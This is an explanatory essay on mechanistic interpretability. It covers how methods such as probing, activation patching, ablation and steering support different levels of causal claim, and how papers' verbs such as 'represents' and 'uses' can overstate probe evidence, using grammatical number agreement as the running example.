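# How interpretability papers word their causal claims, and what their evidence supports

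## How do researchers look inside a neural network, and what kinds of evidence do they get?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Developers choose how a network will learn, but an automatic training procedure sets its parameters, often billions of them, so nobody writes down the steps the network uses to reach an answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes two ways of recovering those steps. In reverse engineering, researchers take the network apart and try to work out what each part does. In concept-based interpretability, they start from a concept, such as sentiment or grammatical number, and search the network for parts that correspond to it.

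Interpretability papers tend to describe their results with a few short verbs, such as a layer "encodes" part of speech, a model "uses" a feature, or a set of attention heads "implements" an algorithm. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that these are claims about causal influence inside the model. The experiments behind such claims vary greatly in what they can establish, and papers sometimes use a strong verb when the evidence is weak. To judge whether the verb fits the evidence, readers need to know something about what a language model computes and how researchers can intervene partway through that computation.

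### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next token, where a token is a common word or part of a less common one. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) goes through this computation in Pythia-70m, a small model released for research. Its vocabulary has 50,304 tokens, of which "The" is number 510. The model looks up a stored list of 512 numbers for each token in the input, and the rest of the computation starts from these lists.

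The lists then pass through a series of layers, six in Pythia-70m and 64 in some larger models. A layer adds to the numbers at each token's position and does not overwrite them:

new total = old total + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Each token has its own stream, and later parts of the model use what earlier parts have added to it.

Of the two added terms, only attention moves information from one token's stream to another's. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes three shorter lists at every position, called the query, the key and the value. When the query at one position matches the key at an earlier position, the head gives the earlier position a high weight and copies over a large share of its value. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model compares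 the total at the final position with a stored list for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, English requires "are", because the verb agrees with "keys" rather than with the nearer, singular noun "cabinet". *Under the Hood* (2018) uses the term "attractor" for a noun that comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number. A model that relied on the nearest noun would predict "is". For a model to predict "are", information about "keys" has to reach the position of "cabinet", where the model predicts the next word.

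Solinsky and Pakhomov began with a hypothesis about the route from subject to verb. They described it for "The man I saw yesterday", but it applies easily to "keys" as well. They proposed that the stored list for "keys" would contain a mark for plural. In some attention head, the query at the last position would match the key at the subject noun, so the head would give "keys" a high weight and copy the plural mark across. The output of that layer would turn "plural noun" into something closer to "plural verb next". That mark would also be in the stored lists for "are", "have" and "do", so it would raise their logits. They expected the actual mechanism to be messier, with several marks for plural and perhaps several heads copying them.

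Three terms recur in all such accounts. An activation is the set of numbers that the network computes at one internal point while processing an input, for example the 512 numbers at "keys" after the third layer. A component is a part of the network that researchers can study by itself, such as a head, a neuron or a layer. A direction is a line through the space of possible activations. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and 512 numbers fix a point in a space of 512 dimensions. If activations for sentences with plural subjects tend to fall on one side of that space and those for sentences with singular subjects on the other, a line from one side to the other is a direction for grammatical number, and a single figure gives an activation's position along it. The working hypothesis that many concepts correspond to directions has a good deal of support. *Understanding AI from the Inside*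 (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also lists counterexamples.

### Four ways of getting evidence

Probing leaves the model alone. Researchers collect activations from many sentences, label each with the property of interest, and train a separate classifier, the probe, to predict the label. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, did this for BERT, a twelve-layer model that fills in blanked-out words. Their probe had the form

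p(singular) = σ(θ · r + b)

where r is the activation at a word (768 numbers), θ a list of learned weights, b a learned constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is an accuracy, or a measure of how much uncertainty about the property the activations remove. For nouns and verbs the figure was close to 100 per cent at every layer. A property that a probe can predict in this way is decodable. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats such a result as an upper bound on the relevant information that the model could use.

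Activation patching replaces an activation from one run of the model with the activation from another. Researchers usually use a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the property under study, and *CausalGym* (2024) supplies templates that generate many such pairs. A researcher runs "The keys to the cabinet", saves the activation at "keys" in some layer, then runs "The key to the cabinet" with the saved activation in place of the one at "key" and measures how far the output moves. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, scores agreement by adding the logits of "are" and "were" and subtracting those of "is" and "was", so a positive score means a plural verb. In an invented example, the singular sentence scores −3, the plural sentence +3, and the patched run +1.5. The patch has moved the score 4.5 of the 6 points between the two sentences, a recovery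 of 0.75.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero, to an average, or to a value from another input, and records how much worse the model does. Researchers can do the same with a direction. Schiffman looked for a single direction that carries grammatical number in each of six models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, using 1,200 prompts in which the second noun always had the opposite number to the subject. The measure was the probability that a plural prompt gets a higher agreement score than a singular one, which is 1 for perfect performance and 0.5 for guessing. Deleting the direction from the activation at the last token lowered this figure to 0.25 or less, while keeping only the direction left it at 0.91 or more. The score after deletion is below chance, which could happen if the model used the number of the nearer noun instead of the subject's,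 though other kinds of damage might also explain it.

Steering adds a chosen direction v to the activations while the model runs:

new activation = old activation + α · v

The researcher chooses the strength α and often sets v to the average activation on plural sentences minus the average on singular ones. The researcher then measures a change in behaviour, such as the rise in the probability of "are" as α grows. Schiffman used a variant that sets the strength separately for each input, so that the activation ends up equally far from the average on the other side. On "The key next to the cabinets", the probability of "is" dropped from 0.51 to 0.01, while that of "are" rose from 0.06 to 0.75. When the same intervention was applied throughout a longer text, GPT-2 Medium continued the opening of the American Declaration of Independence with "all men is created equal".

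### The causal ladder

Probing tells a researcher what goes together, and the other three methods tell what happens after a change. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions along these lines into three levels, often drawn as the rungs of a ladder. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to interpretability, with a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example. For grammatical number, the three questions and a provisional place for each method look like this:

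| Level | Question about the example | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Observational | Do the activations at layer 8 differ systematically between sentences with plural and singular subjects? | Probing |
| 2. Interventional | If a researcher changes those activations, does the model shift between "are" and "is", on average over many sentences? | Activation patching, ablation, steering |
| 3. Counterfactual | In the run where the model completed "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", would it have chosen "is" if the layer-8 activation had been a singular one? | None of the four without further assumptions |

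If h is the activation and y is the verb, the first question is whether p(y | h) differs from p(y), meaning whether knowing the activation helps predict the verb. The second concerns p(y | do(h := h′)), the probability of the verb when someone sets the activation to h′ and lets the rest of the computation run. An activation can predict the verb without having any effect on it, just as a barometer reading predicts a storm but moving the needle doesn't cause one. The difference between the second level and the third is subtler. An intervention may shift the average over 600 sentences while leaving a hundred of them unchanged, and we can't tell from the average whether "The keys to the cabinet" is among the hundred. Joshi and colleagues take from Pearl the rule that evidence from one level cannot by itself support a claim at the next.

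Patching's place at the second level is provisional because a researcher can run the same sentence through the same model twice, once with a patch and once without, whereas a doctor cannot treat a patient and also leave the same patient untreated. Comparing the two runs looks much like answering a third-level question. Joshi and colleagues still put patching at the second level because a counterfactual needs a statement of what stays fixed while one thing changes. They consider it an open research question when interventions and counterfactuals coincide in a transformer. Their caution seems excessive if the claim is only about one activation in one run. It has more force if the claim is about number, since the patched activation may also carry other information.

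### Experiments that leave several explanations standing

Researchers can run an experiment without error, at the level their question demands, and still find that two or more explanations fit the result. Statisticians call an answer identified only when the data, together with the stated assumptions, rule out every other answer.

Suppose a probe can decode the subject's grammatical number from the activation at layer 8, and the model's verbs agree with their subjects. Later layers may be using the number information at layer 8. Or an earlier layer may have sent that information both to layer 8 and, by a separate route, to the output, in which case the copy at layer 8 has no effect. Probe accuracy would be the same either way, so collecting more sentences won't distinguish the two explanations, but intervening at layer 8 can.

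Interventions can also mislead when they test too few examples. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that they could not study agreement with a single pair of verbs. "Is" and "are" also help to form the present progressive ("is running"), so a feature that affects this pair may have to do with tense and not number. They therefore measured the effect over many verb pairs. Using a single pair of sentences could mislead too. One feature that looked like it marked plural nouns turned out to respond to plural nouns for humans, such as "children", and another affected the verb only when other words separated it from the subject. In each case, a narrower experiment would have been valid for the examples it tested, but researchers would naturally have given the feature the wrong name, "plural feature".

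Two different accounts of the same model can both fit the evidence. Schiffman describes number in Llama-3.1-8B as a single axis at the last token, with singular at one end and plural at the other. Solinsky and Pakhomov, who worked mainly on Pythia-70m and report similar results for Llama-3.1-8B, found that removing or adding plural features changed the verb, and that doing the same with singular features was less effective. They suggest that the model marks plural and leaves singular unmarked. The two accounts are compatible, because activations with and without a mark will also spread out along a line. But "the model has a number axis" and "the model has a plural mark" are different claims about how it works, and a successful flip along the axis fits both.

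Behaviour alone is even weaker evidence of how a network works. Schiffman trained three small transformers from different random starting points to predict the next state in a chain of four states. All three reached an accuracy of 74.8 per cent, about the best possible on that task. Their weights had almost nothing in common. Each network carried the task in a three-dimensional part of its activations, and these parts lay at nearly right angles to one another. But when Schiffman fitted a simple mathematical model to each network's activity, the dynamics were nearly identical. A claim about what one network computes could therefore hold for all three, but not a claim about which direction in its activations it uses.

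A paper's wording can easily blur the difference between information a model contains and information it uses. Suppose that a probe at layer 8 of a twelve-layer model predicts the number of the subject almost perfectly. The paper could report that "number is decodable at layer 8", which would be true even if layers 9 to 12 ignored the information. Reporting that "the model uses number" would imply that erasing the information makes the model worse at choosing verb forms, which no one has yet tested. Lasri and colleagues also distinguish the two, noting that a property has to be decodable before a model can use it, but that being decodable does not show use. The difference appears in practice in Pythia-70m, where Solinsky and Pakhomov found more features that marked plural nouns than features that changed the verb when altered. The extra features carry number, but there is no evidence that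 the model uses them to choose the verb.

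## What does a paper assert when it says "represents", "encodes", "uses" or "implements"?

The sentence "layer 8 represents grammatical number" may report that a probe reached 97 per cent accuracy, or it may explain why a model picks "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) points out that "representation" in machine learning is often just another name for an intermediate activation, so every layer of every network has representations. Philosophers of cognitive science reserve the word for something that helps to explain behaviour, in the sense that the system would have failed at the task if it hadn't represented the property.

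Most of the verbs in interpretability papers allow a weak and a strong reading in the same way. No standard fixes either one. For subject-verb agreement in a twelve-layer model, they come out roughly as follows:

| Wording | What must be true on a weak reading | What must be true on a strong reading |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 "correlates with" number | Its activations differ on average between sentences with singular and plural subjects | The difference remains when related properties, such as the number of the nearer noun, stay fixed |
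| Number "is decodable from" layer 8 | Some probe predicts number in new sentences | A simple probe predicts it, of a kind that later layers could match |
| Layer 8 "encodes" number | Number is decodable from layer 8 | Number maps onto activations by a regular scheme, and later layers read it by the same scheme |
| Layer 8 "represents" number | Layer 8 carries information about number | Later layers use that information to choose the verb, and layer 8 can get the number wrong |
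| The model "stores" a fact | The parameters somehow allow the model to produce the fact | A particular set of parameters holds the fact, and editing them changes it and little else |
| Layer 8 "mediates" agreement | Some of the subject's effect on the verb passes through layer 8 | The effect passes through layer 8 because the activation there carries number |
| A direction "controls" the verb | Moving the activation along it changes the verb in some sentences | In normal operation, the position along it settles which verb form the model prefers |
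| The model "uses" number | Erasing the information about number makes the choice of verb worse | Later layers choose the verb according to that information, and would choose the other form if it changed |
| The model "computes" number | It arrives at the right number for the test inputs | It derives the number through intermediate steps and doesn't just retrieve stored answers |
| A set of heads "implements" an algorithm | The heads produce the outputs that the algorithm would produce | Each step of the algorithm corresponds to something in the heads, and altering that part has the effect the algorithm predicts |
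| "The circuit" for agreement | These components together reproduce the model's choice of verb on the test sentences | The full model relies on these components, and no other set would do as well |

### From "correlates with" to "the circuit"

"Correlates with" and "is decodable from" are the most modest phrases, though "decodable" depends on the decoder, since a large probe can extract information that a simple one misses. "Encodes" adds the idea of a code. Vilarroya (2017), in *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, asked neuroscientists for their intuitive definition of representation and received 102 replies. Those who wrote "encode" or "code" seemed to mean a formal correspondence between parts of the neural pattern and the feature in the world. Others wrote that the activity "carries information", or that it "designates", "maps" or "mirrors" something. Vilarroya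 warns against inferring a theory from the choice of verb. The same caution seems right for machine learning, where an author may write "encodes" just to avoid repeating "represents".

"Stores" usually refers to parameters, because they persist between runs and activations do not. The weak reading requires only that the information be somewhere in the parameters, which must be true if a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". An extreme form of the strong reading would give each concept its own neuron. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, examines that idea with a two-part test. The unit must be active when the concept is present, and removing or manipulating the unit must change the part the concept plays in the network's predictions. Proposed units often respond only weakly to their supposed concept and do not share its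 functional role. Freiesleben concludes that networks may learn human concepts but do not store them in individual units.

"Mediates", "controls" and "uses" are all causal verbs, so a probe cannot support any of them, but they differ in meaning. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) shows how little "mediates" requires with the example of the frog's optic tectum, a brain region that responds to small dark moving spots and mediates the frog's snapping at prey. A stroke there might change the snapping, but not through anything the region represents. Stimulating the right neurons might make the frog snap at a worm that isn't there, and in that case the content of the activity matters. Both effects pass through the tectum. Similarly, an intervention at layer 8 of a transformer might spoil agreement by disrupting the activation in general, and "mediates" would still be true in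 the weak sense.

"Controls" suggests that the component determines the outcome. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers stimulated neurons that prefer one direction of motion, and the reported direction of moving dots shifted towards it. "Biased" is a fair verb for that result, but "controlled" would imply that these neurons also determine the report when nobody is stimulating them, which stimulation can't establish by itself. Similarly, if a model writes "are" when a researcher adds enough of a steering direction, that doesn't by itself show that the direction determines whether the model writes "are" when nobody adds it.

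The gap between the readings is widest for "computes" and "implements". *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a language model as a function from strings of text to a list of scores. This fully describes the inputs and outputs, but interpretability research tries to explain the process between them, and many processes can realise the same function. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) contrasts calculation with a look-up table, which pairs each input with its output. A multiplication table up to 12 × 12 is right for every problem it lists but has no answer for 13 × 12.

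Researchers can test for pure look-up by giving a model inputs that it cannot have memorised. Yetman discusses the case of Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without the rules or any picture of the board. Its next move was legal up to 99.99 per cent of the time. The researchers then retrained it on games that left out a quarter of the game tree, so it never saw many of the possible positions, and tested it on ordinary games. It still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time. A plain table of stored answers is therefore implausible, and "computes" is a reasonable verb here even on the strong reading. "Implements" needs more evidence, because the result doesn't show which steps the network goes through. To show that, researchers have to match the steps of a proposed algorithm to parts of the network, and causal abstraction is one formal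 way to do this.

Calling a set of components "the circuit for agreement", rather than "a circuit for agreement", suggests that no other set does the job. Schiffman's three small transformers, which reached the same accuracy with almost entirely different weights, are a reason not to assume that the circuit found in one network is also the circuit in another. Even within a single network, finding one adequate set of components does not rule out a second. The phrase also omits a restriction on the inputs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* uses the word "task" for a chosen subset of all possible inputs, and a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour on that subset may fail outside it.

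### What it takes to represent something

"Represents" is the hardest of these verbs to interpret, partly because several disciplines use it. Baker and colleagues, who come from neuroscience, computer science and philosophy, sort its uses into three levels.

At the first level, representation as information, an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on, as long as the dependence isn't spurious. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. At the second, representation as usable, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or be in a format that the rest of the system could read. Either condition can hold without the other. The signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, which is useful, but extracting it takes a lot of further processing. A rat in a maze may carry easily readable information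 about the texture of the walls that doesn't help it find food. At the third level, representation as used, the state must causally affect what happens downstream.

A linear probe is a standard tool of the second level. Researchers who use one assume that later layers can pick up linearly decodable information, and they measure how much of it is there. For a language model, Baker and colleagues place a claim at the third level only when intervening on the state changes the output in a predictable way. Evidence for the first two levels is observational, so both sit on the bottom rung of Pearl's causal ladder, while the third typically calls for an intervention. The levels therefore don't match Pearl's rungs number for number.

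Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels. They say the later ones are not necessarily more correct, and that each suits different questions. An engineer who wants to retrain a model for a new job needs to know what information it contains in a readable form, not whether the old model used it. The third level also misses some cases. Someone who has memorised a sentence in a foreign language by sound alone has a state that doesn't yet influence how they respond to speakers of the language, though it may once they learn more. But only the concepts are unranked, not the evidence for them. An author may choose the third sense, but must then support it with an experiment that can test for it.

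Pohl and colleagues divide the subject differently, by the relations that neuroscientists try to establish between a response r, the feature s that it may represent, and other features n. Their formulas use entropy, H, which measures uncertainty, and mutual information, I, which measures how much of the uncertainty about one variable disappears when another is known:

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

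specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

Sensitivity, specificity and invariance each run from 0 to 1. Sensitivity is high when the feature can be inferred from the response, and specificity is high when the feature accounts for most of the variation in the response. Invariance is high when other features make no difference to the response once that feature is fixed.

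Suppose, in an invented case, that the subject's number s and a nearer noun's number n are independent, and that each is singular or plural with equal probability. The activation r takes a different value for each of the four combinations. The subject's number then has one bit of uncertainty and the activation has two, and knowing the activation removes the whole bit about the subject. Sensitivity is therefore 1/1 = 1, so a probe could predict the subject's number perfectly. Specificity is only 1/2. With the subject's number fixed, the activation's remaining bit depends entirely on the nearer noun, so invariance is 1 − 1/1 = 0. A paper that reported only the probe could truthfully write that the layer represents the subject's number, but readers would not learn that it represents the nearer noun's number just as well.

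The choice of test sentences can hide the problem completely. Pohl and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which every red apple is ripe and every green one unripe, so a brain response to colour looks like a response to ripeness. The same mistake in a study of agreement would be to use only sentences whose two nouns are both singular or both plural. Including sentences with attractors, such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the nouns differ in number, serves the same purpose as including green apples that are ripe.

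The fourth relation, functionality, has no formula of this kind. A response is functional when later processes use the information in it. Pohl and colleagues write that "use implies causality", so correlations and information measures cannot establish whether a response is functional. Like Baker and colleagues, they don't treat one kind of finding as stronger than the others.

Harding's proposal is closer to interpretability practice, because it concerns language models and makes each requirement testable. A pattern of activations represents a property if it bears information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and an activation could in principle misrepresent the property. A successful probe is enough to show that the pattern bears the information. To show use, a researcher has to reduce the information about the property, leave the activation otherwise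 unchanged, and find that performance gets worse. The reduction has to be measured by every probe that plausibly resembles what the later layers do.

Harding considers a case in which BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children ... at us" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". If the model relies on information about whether the nouns are singular or plural, removing that information should leave the two verb forms about equally probable. But the same activation may also carry the sentence's grammatical structure, including which noun is the subject. An intervention that damages both would also disrupt the choice of verb, and a researcher could mistake this for evidence that the model relies on number.

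The misrepresentation criterion is meant to explain errors. If BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, a researcher might suggest that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation only makes sense if an activation can misrepresent a word's part of speech. Carrying information about the part of speech isn't enough, since smoke carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it.

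Yetman accepts versions of the first two criteria but rejects the third, because success depends on how a system uses a representation as well as on whether the representation is accurate. A map of Toronto that is right only about the highways will still serve a driver who stays on them, and a perfectly accurate map will reliably get someone lost if they always hold it with south at the top, believing that to be north. Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, when a good map should explain how someone gets around the whole city. Yetman's version may be the better general theory, but Harding's is better suited to reporting experiments, because an experiment that tests only agreement supports at most the claim that "layer 8 represents number for the purpose of agreement".

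### Do researchers share a meaning?

A paper could use "represents" without explaining it if specialists already agreed on what it means. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) surveyed specialists to test for such agreement. They recruited participants by sending 14,338 emails and advertising online, and 736 people completed the survey. After exclusions, the main analysis covered 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers.

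Participants read short accounts of experiments in which part of the brain responded to pictures, usually of faces. They then rated six descriptions of that response from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"): the brain activity represented the stimulus, carried information about it, was about it, responded to it, processed it, or identified it.

Each participant took the survey's four studies in random order. The first varied whether the response came from a single neuron or from a whole brain area. In the second, the area responded either to faces alone or to faces and houses. In the third, some participants learned only that the area's response correlated with faces, while others learned, from words and diagrams, that the area was part of a larger network and so had a function. In the fourth, an area that normally responds to faces responded once to a house, and participants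 judged whether descriptions of the response as an error were acceptable.

Neuroscientists and psychologists accepted "responds to", "processes" and "carries information about". For "represents", their average answer in the first study was "neither agree nor disagree", and they were similarly uncertain in the second and third. Answers clustered around the average, so respondents had not split into two camps. It made very little difference whether the response came from a neuron or a brain area. Agreement with the six descriptions taken together rose when the response was to faces alone, but for "represents" by itself the effect was significant only among psychologists, and it was small. Evidence of function had a slight effect on the six together, short of the threshold Favela and Machery had set in advance, and no measurable effect on "represents". In the fourth study, neuroscientists and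 psychologists tended to reject the idea that the brain had misrepresented the house as a face, while philosophers were less reluctant to accept it. Yet the overwhelming majority in all three groups said that cognition involves representations.

The third and fourth results fit poorly with accounts such as Harding's, which treat use and the possibility of error as central. The third is weaker than it looks, because nobody in the story stimulated or disabled the area, and a diagram of connections is thin evidence that the rest of the brain uses a response. Participants might have answered differently if they had read about such an intervention. They were also judging brains, and people who work on language models may use such terms differently.

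Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation is imprecise and that scientists should either reform it or give it up. Richmond (2023), in a commentary with the same title, accepts the findings but not the conclusion. Richmond thinks the conclusion assumes that a concept is useful only if it sorts cases into those that fall under it and those that don't. Researchers who model traffic as a fluid, for example, would have no sensible answer if asked whether the traffic on a given road is a fluid, but the equations of fluid mechanics still help them. Richmond suggests studying what scientists can do with a concept once they apply it, such as what they can predict. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, also regard the ambiguity as a sign of science in progress and not as a defect.

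Richmond's reply works as a defence of the concept in planning research, but it is less help to someone reading a result. Nobody infers from a fluid model of traffic that cars are liquid, whereas a reader of "layer 8 represents number" may well infer that deleting the number information would damage agreement. Whether that inference is safe depends on which sense of "represents" the author meant.

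Baker, Richmond and colleagues also surveyed researchers informally. At a 2024 conference on computational neuroscience, they asked visitors to their poster to place a sticker on a grid. One axis was the level at which the visitor thinks about representations, and the other was the level at which they use the word in publications. The answers varied widely, but no one reported publishing at a higher level than they think. Some, for instance, think of representations as used but publish on them as usable. This is weak evidence that authors don't overstate their views in print, since the sample was small and nobody compared the answers with the visitors' papers. Readers may still take the word in a stronger sense than the author meant.

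### When "represents" overstates a probe result

The weak sense has philosophical support. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probing with a long tradition that explains representation in terms of carrying information. If that tradition is right, a probe bears directly on what a language model represents, and an author who defines the word this way and reports a successful probe has made a true claim. Yetman complains that machine learning uses "representation" so liberally that it no longer picks out a useful kind of thing. If Yetman is right, the author's claim conveys little, but it is not an overclaim.

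The word "represents" causes trouble when a paper infers more from it than decodability supports. A simple check is to replace "layer 8 represents number" with "number is decodable from layer 8" and see whether the rest of the argument still holds. "Layer 8 represents number better than layer 3" passes if the same kind of probe did better at layer 8. "The model chooses 'are' because layer 8 represents number" fails, and so does the claim that editing the representation will correct agreement errors, because both assume that the model uses the information.

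One of Harding's examples shows how easily a writer can use "represents" in the stronger sense. GPT-3 reads "The doctor told the patient he was unwell" and answers that the doctor was unwell. With "she" in place of "he", it answers that the patient was unwell. A researcher might explain this by saying that the model represents the doctor as male. That explanation depends entirely on the word "represents", and a probe that could decode "male" from the activation at "doctor" would not justify it.

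A paper can also overclaim about what a model represents without claiming that the model uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) separates the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction in activation space, from its content, and asks what makes the content cats and not dogs or cat-shaped things. Probing doesn't settle this, because the researcher supplies the label. If cat-shaped things are as decodable as cats, "the model represents cats" is true in the weak sense, but misleading if it implies that the content is cats rather than cat-shaped things. Interventions don't necessarily settle it either. Baker and colleagues note that researchers established the role of the frog's tectum in catching prey decades ago, but still disagree about whether it represents food or small moving objects.

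Larger conclusions need more support. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) disputes the argument that different AI models represent a single structure of reality because their internal representations resemble one another. It does not object to the ordinary engineering use of "representation". Similar activations in two models do not by themselves show what either model represents, let alone that both represent the world as it is.

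The remaining papers write "represents" without defining it or inferring anything from it. Joshi and colleagues would read the verb as a causal claim, which seems too strict when it plainly describes a table of probe accuracies. Titles and abstracts lack that context, and Favela and Machery's results give little reason to expect readers to agree on a default meaning. Anyone who audits papers by assigning each verb to one level of the causal ladder has to choose a reading for these cases, and the count of overclaims will depend on that choice. Authors who mean "decodable" can avoid the problem by using that word.

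After a successful probe, it is fair to write "The model may use this information", and that possibility is a good reason to try an intervention. Baker and colleagues observe that many researchers assume that information is probably used if it is present, relevant and easy to decode. They call this assumption reasonable but not always justified.

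## What does a successful probe show?

How strongly easy decoding suggests that a model uses the information depends partly on what a probe's accuracy measures. To train a linear probe for the subject's number, a researcher might run 10,000 sentences through a model, save one activation from layer 8 for each, label each subject as singular or plural, and set aside 2,000 sentences for testing. The probe computes a probability for each label from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Training adjusts the probe's weights to make the correct labels of the other 8,000 sentences as probable as possible, without changing the language model. The probe's accuracy is the share of the 2,000 test sentences for which it gives the correct label the higher probability.

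An accuracy of 97 per cent is an estimate of how often the probe would be right on new sentences of the same kind. It shows that some set of weights can extract grammatical number from layer 8 almost without error. But the researcher found those weights by training the probe on labels, and the procedure doesn't check whether any part of the language model has similar weights.

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) probed BERT for six linguistic properties. Its probe for named entities, such as people and places, was 93.5 per cent accurate, but always guessing the most common label would have scored 86.1 per cent. Its probe for the start of a phrase was less accurate, at 85.1 per cent, but beat its baseline of 59.3 per cent by much more.

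Scores for different properties aren't comparable even after such a correction. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) decoded the speaker's identity from a speech model with 94.5 per cent accuracy and individual speech sounds with 70.3 per cent, but they point out that these scores don't establish which of the two shapes the activations more. A probe can also succeed by detecting a correlated property. Many words almost always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe for grammatical category may just be recognising words.

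In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes reading every score against a floor and a ceiling. The floor is what a classifier can predict from simple properties of the input, without the model. The ceiling is what anyone could predict from the full input, and the distance between them is the headroom:

share of headroom recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Some well-known results look weaker on this measure. Probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and economic status from a chatbot's activations with an accuracy of 0.94 to 0.98, but a classifier given only short word sequences from the conversation reached 0.92 to 0.98. Other results remain strong. Probes for whether a statement is true, trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, scored 0.97, while the text classifier was at chance (0.49). The probes therefore closed about 94 per cent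 of the gap between the text classifier's score and a perfect score.

### Two numbers, one of which matters

Even a probe that beats every baseline can decode something the model doesn't use. Suppose an activation is two numbers, (a, b). Both are +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. The model scores "are" against "is" by computing 3a + 0b, so it uses a but not b.

| Change to the activation | Accuracy of a probe on a | Accuracy of a probe on b | Accuracy of the model's verbs |
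|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Set b to 0 | 100% | 100% before the change, 50% after | 100% |
| Set a to 0 | 100% before the change, 50% after | 100% | 50% |

A probe on b therefore scores 100 per cent, and deleting b does not change the model's behaviour. Deleting a ruins the behaviour but leaves the probe on b as accurate as before.

A probe trained on both numbers also doesn't show which of them the model uses. Since a and b are identical in the data, ordinary training would give them equal weight, and if a were slightly noisier, the probe would rely more on b. Deleting the equal-weight direction sets both numbers to zero and disrupts the model's choice of verb. This shows that something along that direction matters, but not that the model uses everything the probe uses.

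Real networks can easily carry a number like b. Layers add to the residual stream without overwriting it, so information can remain there after its last use, or arrive with the input and never be needed.

### The early experiments, 2019 to 2020

Researchers identified most of these problems while studying models that are now obsolete. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much of a probe's accuracy came from the probe itself. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition, and trained probes to predict these tags from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A probe can learn this task only by memorising which tag goes with each word. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored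 97.3 and 92.8, so its high accuracy on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. Selectivity can rank layers differently from accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second gave better selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is too unlike language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same random tag in the control task. Researchers still use variants of the method. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), a probe on a bracket task was right every time, while probes trained on shuffled labels reached about 24 per cent, no better than the baseline. Such controls help to rule out memorisation by the probe, but they can't show that the model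 uses the information, and a probe on b would pass them.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks keep information that their task doesn't require. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using a training set in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help. They then compared these networks with others trained on the same number of ordinary examples. For one type of network, a probe for tense scored 82.8 per cent after the restricted training and 82.9 per cent after the ordinary training, while guessing would score 50 per cent.

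Much of that information came from word vectors pretrained on general text. When the networks started from random word vectors, the scores fell to 63.1 and 63.8 per cent, still above chance. In another experiment, Ravichander and colleagues used artificial strings and a task that depended only on the first letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half the strings, and a probe could still detect whether a string contained a c with accuracy well above chance.

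Elazar and colleagues went on to test directly whether BERT uses the information that probes decode. They trained a linear probe on BERT's final activations, deleted the directions it relied on, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until new probes did little better than guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT predicted words. Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 per cent, whereas removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7. Removing information about where phrases start changed accuracy only from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent, even though a probe had decoded that information with 85.1 per cent accuracy.

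The result for phrases applies only to one point in the network and to inputs where the words to predict were visible. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have processed the information. When the researchers blanked out the words to predict, as in BERT's original training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, slightly more than removing random directions did. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six is too few to say much about properties in general.

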